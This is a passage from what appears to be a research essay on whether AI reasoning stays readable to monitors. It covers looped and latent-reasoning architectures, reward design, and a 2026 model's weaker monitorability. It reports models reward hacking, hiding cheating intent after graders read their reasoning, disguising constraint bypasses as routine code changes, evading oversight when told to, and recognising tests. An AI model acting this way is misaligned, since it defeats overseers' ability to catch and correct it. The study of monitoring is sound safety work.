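where $N$ is the real number of weights, $N_{\text{loop}}$ is the number in the repeated layers, and the two constants come from fitting experiments. However many loops one adds, the bonus can't exceed $\kappa_1N_{\text{loop}}$. If $\kappa_2$ were 1, for illustration, the second loop would bring 63% of the possible bonus, the third 23% and the fourth 9%, while each cost the same. Gao and colleagues saw this pattern in their own tests and chose two loops for that reason.

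Models with many loops are also hard to train. Ouro began with eight loops, but its loss kept jumping, so Zhu and colleagues cut the number to four. Huginn had two failed runs before the successful one. In the first, every position in the text ended up with nearly the same activations, and in the second, the model learned to make no use of its loops. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) reports that three loops without special measures made a small mixture-of-experts model slightly worse, raising its perplexity from 26.3 to 27.6, even though it ran three times as many layers. The paper also proposes a way to stabilise more loops, so two may not remain the practical limit.

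A small number of loops is good for readability, because two loops only double the steps a model can take between one token and the next. Loopie also still writes long responses, of up to 64,000 tokens during its reinforcement learning.

### A private vocabulary

Ordinary hardware and software are built to process tokens, so another approach has models reason in new tokens that start with no meaning. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 such tokens, with names like TOKEN_A, to existing models. Before answering, the model writes a sequence of up to 128 of them instead of an explanation.

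To give the tokens a use, Ramji and colleagues showed the model a question, a written solution, a string of the new tokens and the answer. They restricted attention so that the new tokens could draw on the written solution but the answer could not do so directly, which meant that anything useful in the solution could reach the answer only through the new tokens. The model then practised without the written solution, and after three rounds of this the researchers applied reinforcement learning.

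For Qwen3-8B, the results were close to those of the same model trained to reason in words:

| Test | In words | In the new tokens | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.6% | 90.8% | 1,671 → 144 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 58.1 | 58.8 | 735 → 171 |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science) | 51.5% | 50.5% | 1,382 → 174 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 25.6% | 24.4% | 9,343 → 3,438 |

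Developers would be tempted to give up two points on MATH-500 to generate less than a tenth of the text, but the chain of thought would then be useless to a human reader. Ramji and colleagues found that shuffling the new tokens lowered the MATH-500 score by about 8 points, so their order carries information, but nobody knows what the tokens mean.

The written reasoning in this comparison was weak, though, because the researchers had switched off Qwen3's "thinking mode", which produces much longer chains. Zhu and colleagues measured 66.7% for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, well over twice the score of either method here. The model also seems to have relied less on the new tokens on that test. It could write at most 128 of them, so at least 3,300 of its 3,438 tokens must have been ordinary text. These results therefore show that a private code can replace short explanations, but not whether it can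 replace the long reasoning that frontier models rely on.

These results are also hard to reconcile with the bandwidth argument. A token from a vocabulary of 64 carries at most 6 bits, about a third of what an ordinary token can carry, so 128 of them carry at most 768 bits. The model wrote less even though each token could carry less information. Much of ordinary written reasoning must therefore be wording that the model can do without, and cutting it doesn't require feeding activations back into the model.

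### Adding a channel beside the text

The full-bandwidth transformer is a more direct test of the argument, because it keeps writing ordinary text and adds the missing channel alongside. At each step Wang and colleagues combine the token just written, $e_t$, with the final activations from the previous step, $h_{t-1}$:

$$u_t=(W^H h_{t-1})\odot\sigma(W^G e_t).$$

Here $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices, $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. In effect, the token sets how strongly each returning activation comes through. The result $u_t$ goes into the first layer, so the unwritten work passes through the layers again from the start. This adds less than 1% to the computation needed to generate a token.

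Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion weights. The table shows the models' scores on two mathematics tests and two programming tests after fine-tuning. The middle columns show the same model with the extra channel off, with it on, and with it on after a second pass through the prompt.

| Test | Ordinary, 400B tokens | Channel off | Channel on | On, with second pass | Ordinary, 1,000B tokens |
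|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 67.9 | 71.0 | 71.8 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.4 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval | 44.9 | 46.5 | 47.2 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| MBPP | 40.3 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 41.7 | 41.9 |

Switching the channel on in the same model raised the GSM8K score by about 3 points, which is good evidence that the channel itself helps there. It changed the scores on the other three tests by less than a point in either direction. The second pass helped more consistently. Training the full-bandwidth model on 400 billion tokens took as much compute as training an ordinary model on 512 billion, so the fairest comparison would be with an ordinary model trained on 512 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues didn't train one. Its scores would probably fall between those in the first and last columns, which would leave the new design with a small advantage on most tests. That advantage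 would be useful to a developer, but it is much smaller than one might expect from a ratio of 7,400 to 1.

Other groups are already working on the idea. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) also describes a model in which a layer can use what deeper layers computed for the previous token. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) notes that generating text takes the same amount of compute as in a transformer, but training and processing a prompt both require extra passes.

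Before fine-tuning, the model also often wrote shorter solutions with the channel on, as one would expect if it were doing some of the reasoning in its activations. The effect was weaker after fine-tuning on written solutions. Wang and colleagues suspect that those examples taught the model to write out every step again, and that training it on its own output might keep its solutions short. They acknowledge that the design makes chains of thought harder to monitor, and suggest probes on the activations as a partial remedy.

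### What has favoured text so far

Even if hidden channels improve performance, they slow training, which is a large part of why nearly every strong model since 2017 has done without them. Information in an ordinary transformer only moves from lower layers to higher ones, so a computer can process every position of a training text at once. A model with 24 layers can therefore process a text of 8,192 tokens in 24 sequential steps, one per layer. If each token needed the previous token's final activations, the same text would take $8{,}192\times24=196{,}608$ sequential steps, and most of the chips would sit idle.

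Loops avoid this problem because they only add depth. Feedback from one token to the next does have it. COCONUT, for example, needs a separate pass for every vector, in sequence. Wang and colleagues found an approximation that takes less compute. They process the whole text normally, shift the final activations one position to the right, and process the whole text again with these as extra input. Three passes were enough for the activations to settle, and most of the training needs fewer. In their main recipe, 75% of the training used one pass, 22% used two and 3% used three, for an average of 1.28.

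Converting each step to text also removes small errors. If some imprecision lowers the probability of the token "340" from 98% to 97%, the model will almost certainly write "340" anyway, and the next step starts from the same input. (Later steps can still access the slightly wrong activations through attention, but only in higher layers.) When the model feeds a vector straight back in, the error goes in with it. If each step enlarged the error by 5%, it would be about 130 times as large after 100 steps. If each step shrank it by 5%, less than 1% would remain. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained with only one and two passes became unstable when the feedback ran for longer, but using three passes for 3% of training kept it stable for as many as 1,000. This problem looks solvable, at least in a model with 1 billion weights.

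The third advantage of text, and perhaps the hardest to replace, is that people have written down an enormous amount of reasoning in textbooks, proofs and forum arguments. A model that learns to predict this text picks up ways of working through a problem. No such record exists for reasoning in vectors or private tokens, and both COCONUT and the private vocabulary had to learn from written reasoning. COCONUT did no better than answering directly when it had to learn its vectors without written solutions to start from. When Qwen3-8B learned the private vocabulary through reinforcement learning alone, it scored 82.0% on MATH-500, slightly below the 82.4% it scored before this training.

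### Does reinforcement learning change the balance?

Some of these advantages apply to only one stage of training. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate its own attempts one token at a time, so there is no existing text to process in parallel, and feeding activations back adds almost no overhead. The argument is that as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of the compute, developers lose less by choosing a design that trains slowly on text.

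The arithmetic supports this. Suppose pretraining takes a share $p$ of an ordinary model's training compute, and a hidden channel makes pretraining $c$ times as expensive and leaves the rest alone. The total then becomes

$$cp+(1-p)$$

times what it was. With three full passes throughout ($c=3$), the total is 2.8 times as large when pretraining takes 90% of the compute, 2 times when it takes half, and 1.2 times when it takes 10%. But with the mixed recipe ($c=1.28$) the same three cases give 1.25, 1.14 and 1.03. When pretraining takes 90% of the compute, the better recipe alone cuts the total from 2.8 to 1.25, almost as much as reducing pretraining's share to 10% would. Most of the penalty can therefore disappear without any shift to reinforcement learning.

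Reinforcement learning partly has this problem too. To learn from an attempt, the software works out how likely the current model was to produce it. If the current model generated the attempt, the software can record this likelihood during generation. But the attempt often comes from a slightly older version, so the software has to run the finished text through the current one. An ordinary transformer can process the whole text in parallel, while a model with feedback between tokens has to process it step by step or approximate the result. Wang and colleagues found that three parallel passes give a close estimate of the likelihood, but they haven't tried reinforcement learning this way.

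Reasoning in vectors is also harder to train this way, because the training needs varied attempts at the same question so that it can reward the better ones. A model that reasons in words gets this variety by choosing tokens at random. COCONUT's vectors are fully determined by the question, so a developer would have to add randomness some other way.

The evidence from looped models is mixed. Zhu and colleagues tried two kinds of reinforcement learning on Ouro and neither improved it, partly because Ouro can stop looping early on easy tokens, which the fast text-generation software didn't support. Training with a fixed four loops didn't help either. Zhu and colleagues suspect that such small models had little left to gain. Loopie always runs two loops, and its developers report successful reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming.

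So more reinforcement learning weakens the argument that text is better because it can be trained in parallel. Reinforcement learning doesn't by itself make up for the lack of examples to learn from, but it can improve a wordless method that has already learned from written reasoning. It raised the private vocabulary's score on MATH-500 from 88.0% to 90.8%. A developer could pretrain on human writing as usual and add a hidden channel near the end, which is close to what Wang and colleagues did. If this method works at larger scales, the order of training does little to protect readable reasoning.

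### Models that revise a whole draft

Diffusion language models, which revise a whole draft over several passes, are harder to classify. The intermediate drafts may consist of ordinary words, but if the model also carries vectors from one pass to the next, part of its reasoning happens outside the drafts. A model that needs 30 passes to finish 200 tokens can be much faster than one that needs 200 passes.

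Google's DiffusionGemma does carry such vectors. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, June 2026) reported that people can interpret much of this hidden state. Removing almost all the information from the intermediate vectors barely reduced the model's average performance. The model made little use of most of this wide channel, which is another reason not to treat the size of a channel as a measure of hidden reasoning.

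An average can hide the cases that matter most, and Engels and colleagues list when removing the information does damage as an open question. They also expect many existing interpretability tools to work on DiffusionGemma, because most of its architecture is a standard transformer. Redwood Research doubts that the encouraging result will last as models grow. A larger model, or one with more reinforcement learning, might learn to use the spare capacity, and nothing in the design would prevent it. Repeating the test on larger diffusion models would show whether that happens.

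## Does training on outcomes make written reasoning less readable?

Training can make a model's written reasoning harder to follow even if the model has an ordinary design. Most reinforcement learning for reasoning models rewards the final result and ignores the steps, so developers have much less to grade, and the reasoning doesn't have to be understandable to anyone. But there is only weak evidence that rewarding outcomes makes reasoning less readable by itself. In small models, it has often made the reasoning easier to monitor. The clearest measured damage comes from training with graders that read the reasoning.

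### How one reward reaches thousands of tokens

*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual setup. The model writes its reasoning between two markers and then gives an answer in a box. A program gives a reward of 1 if the boxed answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

The software then has to turn that single number into changes to the model. One common method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model attempt the same question several times and compares the attempts. Attempt $i$, with reward $R_i$, gets the score

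$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token in an attempt more or less likely according to this score. The decisive step in a correct solution gets +1.73, and so does a pointless digression or a garbled phrase.

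If garbled phrases are equally common in correct and wrong attempts, the training updates that encourage and discourage them cancel out on average. Those updates still add random variation to the wording, and nothing in the reward pushes it back towards normal English. If garbled phrases are more common in correct attempts, for whatever reason, training makes the model write more of them.

Ignoring the reasoning steps during training also has a safety advantage. Korbak and colleagues point out that such training shapes the chain of thought only through its contribution to the answer, much as it shapes activations. A model's reasoning may therefore still show an intention that training has taught it to keep out of its final output. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about training models not to pursue hidden aims, gives this as the reason to reward only outcomes, since grading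 the reasoning may teach the model to trick the grader.

### What changes when each step earns a reward

The alternative to grading only the outcome is to grade each step. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 by writing that 17 times 20 is 340, 17 times 4 is 78, and the total is 408. The total is right, but the second step is wrong because 17 times 4 is 68. Outcome-based training gives this attempt full marks, while step-based training penalises the error.

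Step-based reward can also produce better answers. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found similar error rates for step and outcome feedback on school-level problems, with less data needed for step feedback, according to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). The 2023 paper used harder problems and far more step labels, and step feedback produced better results even when judged only by final answers. According to *FindTheFlaws* (2025), the model solved 78% of the test problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, with step feedback.

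However, outcome-based training takes much less preparation. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that it needs only the correct answer to each question, with no step labels and no model to grade the steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step feedback can also encourage needlessly long reasoning. Rewarding only outcomes is therefore partly an efficiency choice.

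Neither grading each reasoning step nor grading only the outcome is clearly better for readability. Grading steps rewards reasoning that the grader can follow, but the model may learn to write whatever scores well. Grading only the outcome doesn't create that incentive, but it doesn't stop the wording from becoming less readable during training.

Mathematics is probably a favourable case for outcome-based training, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. According to the 2022 study, rewarding correct answers will probably encourage correct reasoning less strongly in other fields. For example, an agent trained to make software tests pass can succeed by repairing the code or by tampering with the tests.

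### When monitorability improves without a reward for it

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested how outcome-based training affects monitorability. They started with a 1.5-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 and the 4-billion-weight Qwen3-4B, two small open models that already wrote long chains of thought. They trained copies for 800 steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction following, or mixtures of these. The rewards depended only on correct answers and format.

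Most of their tests added a hint to a question. A second model then read the chain of thought and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. The monitorability score is

$$\text{share of influenced answers flagged}\times\text{share of other answers cleared}.$$

A monitor that is right 80% of the time in both cases scores 0.64. A coin flip scores 0.25, so a score of 0.3 is barely better than guessing.

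| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

These averages cover both models and several kinds of test. Monitorability usually improved even though training didn't reward it, which is the "free gift" of the title. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had already reported similar early gains that then levelled off. But some of the contrast between the two columns comes from how Xiong and colleagues calculated the gains. They used the best result from the first 300 steps for the early gain, so random variation alone would make it positive and leave less room for a later gain.

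The training data mattered a great deal. Qwen3-4B became harder to monitor on code questions after training on science, and also on a test of whether it concealed its abilities. Instruction-following data, which asks the model to meet explicit constraints, helped most consistently. When Xiong and colleagues added 600 steps of it after 600 steps on the other data, the best score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B, and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller model. (These runs were longer than the ones they are compared with, which may account for some of the difference.)

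It is less clear whether the models came to rely more on their written reasoning. Xiong and colleagues measured attention from the answer to the reasoning and to the original question. As monitorability rose, attention to the question tended to rise and attention to the reasoning tended to fall. A model that attends more to the question may mention a hint more often without relying more on its written steps. The researchers therefore also replaced the conclusion at the end of the reasoning to see whether the answer changed with it. Among the Qwen3-4B models, those that did well on the hint tests mostly did well on this test too, which suggests that the gains were real. Results for the smaller model were less consistent.

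Another apparent explanation is that training makes a model's responses more predictable. Checkpoints with less varied responses were usually easier to monitor, perhaps because their reasoning had narrowed to a few recognisable patterns. Checkpoints that gave better answers were not reliably easier to monitor.

The gains also depended on the difficulty of the problems. The smaller model's average score was 0.39 after training on easy mathematics problems, but only 0.21 after training on problems it failed at least half the time. The hard problems also improved its abilities much less, because it found few correct solutions to learn from. Frontier developers train their models on hard problems too, but they would normally choose ones the model can solve often enough to learn from, so the lower score may not apply to their models.

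These experiments are far smaller than the training of a frontier model, and the hint tests cover only one way reasoning can mislead. OpenAI has found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains, and hint tests might not detect that change. But the experiments are evidence against the idea that outcome-based training necessarily makes reasoning harder to monitor.

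### Wording that drifts away from English

Some reasoning from frontier models looks strange. In one sample that OpenAI published, a model with instructions not to use code considered using it anyway and wrote, "They can inspect vantage of conversation". The meaning is still fairly clear, because the model then writes that "they" will see that it executed code. Other samples leave out words such as "the" and "is", which shortens the text and makes it only a little harder to read.

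There is no good public estimate of how common or harmful this drift is. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes problems with reproducing the drift in open models and with using language models to detect it. A model that reads garbled text easily may rate it as legible when a human investigator would not.

Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning normally drifts when developers don't train it directly. In the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*, some participants doubt that it does, because Anthropic's models reason in ordinary English. A critic replies that these models' chains of thought have clearly been under substantial training pressure. If so, the models are weak evidence about reasoning that isn't trained directly. Anthropic accidentally exposed the chains of thought to graders in 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6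 and Sonnet 4.6. We can't tell how much this affected their style, but it means these models aren't clean examples of outcome-based training.

Reinforcement learning may not readily find a private language that works. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes an attempt to produce one by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems and reasoning that did not look like mathematics a person could understand. The model sometimes fooled the monitor that judged the reasoning. With a stronger monitor, it failed to find reasoning that was both unreadable and useful in about 4,000 steps, or roughly a billion tokens. Similarly, the private vocabulary in Ramji and colleagues' experiment became useful only when the model could first learn it from written solutions. Both experiments used small models, and a stronger one might find a code more easily.

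A developer can counter drift by checking the form of the reasoning without judging its content. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes two models trained to reason in Cantonese. The reward for a correct answer was multiplied by a score for the language and script of the reasoning, which a program could calculate. Both models learned to reason and answer in Cantonese. Such a check gives a model little reason to hide its intentions, because admitting to cheating does not lower the score if the admission is in Cantonese.

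A more general way to limit drift is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the model's text becomes unlikely by the standards of the model that training started from:

$$R-\beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(x_t)}{\pi_0(x_t)}.$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the current and original models give to each token, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages garbled phrases but can also discourage honest ones. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes open models that learned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. When trained with a KL penalty, the models still cheated but wrote chains of thought about solving the problem properly.

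A plausible explanation is that the original model would rarely write "I will cheat". If the new model is 1,000 times more likely to write it, the penalty for the sentence is $\beta\log 1000$, or about $6.9\beta$. The cheat itself may also be unlikely text, but it earns the reward, while the sentence adds no reward if the model can cheat without it. However, the models trained without the penalty showed more misbehaviour on other tests, so removing it isn't clearly an improvement.

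### What a length penalty removes first

Developers have an obvious reason to shorten reasoning, since every token takes another forward pass. They can subtract a small amount from the reward for each token:

$$R-\lambda n,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. With $\lambda=0.0001$, a correct answer after 2,000 tokens earns 0.8, and the same answer after 1,000 tokens earns 0.9.

A length penalty encourages the model to leave out whatever contributes least to the answer. The model will keep a calculation that it needs, because getting the answer wrong would lower the reward by a full point. A 20-token remark that the tests check only one function, so the rest doesn't matter, lowers the reward by 0.002. If the model can act on that thought without writing it down, the penalty favours leaving it out. Length penalties are therefore likely to remove text that a model writes from habit before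 text that it needs. Some of the most useful evidence of cheating may be text written from habit, because many cheats are simple enough to carry out without written reasoning.

Guan and colleagues list length penalties among the reasons to expect monitorability to decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) made one of their test models less monitorable by compressing its reasoning, though further training then improved its monitorability. The private vocabulary is an extreme case of compression, since a person can't read any of it.

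Shorter reasoning isn't always harder to monitor, however. Xiong and colleagues trained their smaller model on the same mathematics problems with different limits on the length of its responses:

| Maximum length in training | Score on mathematics | Score on code | Average of four areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 6,144 tokens | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

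The model trained with the shortest length limit was the easiest to monitor, although models trained with longer limits gave slightly better answers. Xiong and colleagues suggest that long responses are harder to follow because they contain more rambling and repetition.

Unlike a penalty on every token, a 4,096-token limit doesn't reward a model that finishes in 3,000 tokens for cutting another 500, so it creates no pressure to remove a short remark about the model's plans. The averages are also close to 0.25, the score expected from flipping a coin. The experiment suggests that developers can save compute by cutting wasted tokens without losing monitorability, but it doesn't show that further cuts would also preserve it.

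### How training the output changes the reasoning

Reinforcement learning on a model's outputs can affect its chain of thought even when the grader never sees that chain of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that researchers have observed this spillover.

Training on outcomes can make written reasoning less readable because the same weights produce the reasoning and the output. If training teaches a model not to mention shortcuts to users, the model may stop mentioning them anywhere, including in its reasoning.

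Spillover can also happen because the output depends on the reasoning. Suppose a model takes a shortcut on every task, and half of its chains of thought mention it. The final message mentions the shortcut 60% of the time when the chain of thought does, and 10% of the time when it doesn't. A grader that sees only the final message gives 0 if the message mentions the shortcut and 1 if it doesn't. Attempts whose chain of thought mentions the shortcut then earn 0.4 on average, and the others earn 0.9. Training therefore makes chains of thought that mention the shortcut less likely, even though the grader never sees them. Using separate models for the reasoning and the output would prevent the first kind of spillover, but this second kind would remain if both models were trained on the same reward.

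Rewarding an output for how it looks creates this problem, and developers often do that when they train a model to be polite, harmless or convincing. A reward for correct answers alone doesn't create it. A grader that rewarded the model for admitting the shortcut would push its reasoning toward disclosing it.

### When the grader reads the reasoning

The evidence is clearest against grading the chain of thought directly. *CoT Monitoring* describes earlier OpenAI experiments in which a little of this pressure could reduce cheating, but too much taught the model to cheat while hiding its intent.

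Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the reward put pressure on the model's thoughts (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% relative to the start, while words associated with hacking fell by 61%.

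If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled, since $1.26\times36.4/11.2\approx4.1$. Anyone who tracked hacking by searching for the usual words would have thought the problem was shrinking. But nearly two thirds of the hacks at the end still appeared in the reasoning, so a monitor that read it would have caught many of them.

Google found that in a comparable run where the grader could not see the thoughts, the amount of hacking-related language stayed about the same throughout. This is good evidence that grading the thoughts caused the decline, though it comes from one small run and one comparison.

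OpenAI and Anthropic have both graded chains of thought by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists the affected models, which include GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found the problem with a new automated system. It saw no clear loss of monitorability. The graders gave similar scores with and without access to the reasoning, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant.

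Redwood Research reviewed this evidence and found that it removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised. The remainder comes from the size of the training. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have had ten trillion tokens. If seeing the reasoning changed the grader's verdict only 1% of the time, which OpenAI's comparison couldn't rule out, the pressure would have reached

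$$0.01\times0.015\times10^{13}=1.5\text{ billion}$$

tokens. That is more than in the entire Qwen experiment with the legibility penalty, and on a far stronger model.

Redwood is most worried about rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the graded attempts, and the grader marked it down each time. The model could learn to stop mentioning that wish without any change in its monitorability score. Redwood estimates about a 3% chance that the accident suppressed something like this. A monitor would probably still catch harmful actions, but developers would have lost a warning about the model's aims.

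OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately put pressure on chains of thought. All but one involved more affected samples than the accidents did, yet the experiments did not change the properties OpenAI examined. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties but notes that others might change faster. The reasoning hardly affected OpenAI's graders, so weaker pressure may explain why its result differs from Google's.

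### Which causes save compute?

Length penalties are the clearest case of efficiency reducing readability. A developer that halves the length of its model's reasoning roughly halves the compute needed to generate it, and rivals can do the same. Outcome-based reward also takes little compute, but its effect on readability seems to depend on the training data and the other pressures developers add. Drift in wording saves compute only to the extent that it shortens the reasoning, and simple checks can catch some of it.

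Accidentally grading the chain of thought takes more compute than the safer method of hiding it from the grader, because the grader has more text to process. A grader that can't see the reasoning may be less accurate at spotting cheating, but the developer can also run a separate monitor that doesn't affect the reward. Developers can avoid these accidents, although Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* shows that a leading developer made the mistake more than once. Redwood expects such errors to become more likely as companies hand more of their development work to AI.

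Spillover from training a model's outputs is harder to avoid than accidental grading of its chain of thought. Developers have good reasons to train outputs, so they can't remove the spillover by correcting a mistake or spending a little more on compute. Redwood thinks spillover could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading, and warns against focusing too much on rules that forbid grading the chain of thought.

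The effects can also outlast the training run that caused them, because developers sometimes train new models on text from older ones. If an older model has learned to leave things out of its reasoning, its successor can learn to do the same, even if no grader ever reads the successor's reasoning.

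## Why was GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor?

Several of these pressures affected GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. By OpenAI's own tests, Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days before the release, a news report said that Astra runs some of its layers more than once for each token, a technique called looping, and many safety researchers feared that this would hide its reasoning. But OpenAI had also made other large changes. Its release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Looping probably contributed to the decline in monitorability, but there is at least as much reason to blame the other changes.

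### From the leak to the release

The Information, a technology news site, published the report on 1 September and called the technique recurrent depth, another name for looping. According to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, OpenAI used it in only part of the network, to make the model more efficient. Kahn also mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Those savings are hard to reconcile with experiments that compare the two designs at equal compute, in which looping mainly reduced the number of weights that had to be stored. Astra may therefore have gained less from looping than the news coverage implied.

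Ryan Greenblatt, an outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, 2026). The investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought, and a model that reasoned mostly in its activations would have left them much less to read. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

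Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of the company's present frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This ruled out the worst case, a model that takes 1,000 reasoning steps in activations, which would be about 1,000 times as deep as an ordinary one. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had said the report would be very bad news if true, and he called the reply great news.

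However, the reply compares Astra with GPT-4, not with Sol, so it doesn't establish how much deeper Astra is than Sol. If Sol had half of GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice GPT-4's depth, Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. If Sol was already as deep as Astra, looping added no depth between the two. Outsiders can't tell where in this range the actual increase falls.

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability. In it, Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. OpenAI seems to have done this to some extent, since its researchers told critics that they had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible.

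### What the monitors could see

The system card OpenAI published with Astra reports tests from the suite that Guan and colleagues designed. In each test, Astra did a task and a monitor (GPT-5.6 Sol) answered a question about what Astra had done. The questions covered whether a hint had influenced the answer, which steps Astra had taken to solve a problem, or a property of the result, such as whether Astra had cheated. OpenAI ran each test with three monitors. One was given only the chain of thought, another only the actions and final outputs, and the third everything.

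For most lengths of reasoning, the monitor that read only the chain of thought and the monitor that saw everything both did worse on Astra than on Sol. The monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra. Even so, both monitors that could read the reasoning were substantially more accurate than the one that couldn't.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, often left out or weakened the evidence that the monitor needed, and were more often empty or nearly so. In a made-up example, a monitor flags 90% of the cases it should and clears 95% of the others, for a score of $0.90\times0.95\approx0.86$. If 20% of the chains then become empty and the monitor catches nothing in those, it flags only 72% of the cases it should and the score falls to 0.68, even though the remaining reasoning is as honest as before.

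OpenAI therefore also compared chains of thought of similar length. When both models wrote at length, the gap largely closed in three kinds of test: one with a secret side task, coding tasks that the model can't complete within the rules, and health questions with missing evidence. This suggests that Astra's longer reasoning is often about as informative as Sol's.

However, comparing the models at equal length leaves out much of the problem. Customers choose the effort level, and the model determines how much it writes. At medium effort, Astra wrote far less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test.

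Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote at length in two kinds of test, one involving destructive actions and the other involving health questions in which the patient expressed an opinion. OpenAI had changed something in the task that shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a seemingly independent argument for the answer and didn't reveal the influence. On the impossible coding tasks, Astra's shorter chains also used milder language than Sol's. Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while Sol was more open about bypassing a constraint.

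Although Astra's reasoning was less revealing than Sol's on the health questions with a patient's opinion, its final answers acknowledged the opinion more often. Astra therefore doesn't seem to have learned to conceal the influence from everyone. In the test with the secret side task, however, the actions-only monitor did better on Astra because Astra was worse at hiding what it had done, and OpenAI doesn't count that as a sign of better intentions.

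When OpenAI instructed the models to evade oversight, Astra succeeded more often than Sol. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could disguise reasoning that a task required it to write down.

Astra also did better than Sol on OpenAI's alignment tests. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Part of this drop may have occurred because the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. To explain the whole drop, the monitor would have to catch only about half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, which seems unlikely because Astra's actions were easier to judge. OpenAI also warns that Astra sometimes recognises tests, so its good behaviour in them is limited evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

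### How well can Astra control what it writes?

CoT controllability measures how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning on request probably can't keep a plan out of it either. OpenAI tests for it with CoT-Control, a suite of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a question from an existing benchmark with one instruction, such as to avoid certain words related to the problem, to use only lowercase letters, or to add a given word to each sentence.

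A model has more chances to break an instruction in a longer chain of thought, so OpenAI compared chains of similar length. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. Sol's rate was 16.1%, and an older model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, did so only 1.7% of the time. Astra had the highest rate on all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction. The gap may be larger in ordinary use, because Astra also writes shorter chains, which are easier to control.

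A simple model gives a sense of what changed. Suppose a chain has $n$ sentences, and the model obeys the instruction in each one with probability $q$, independently of the others. It then obeys throughout with probability

$$q^n.$$

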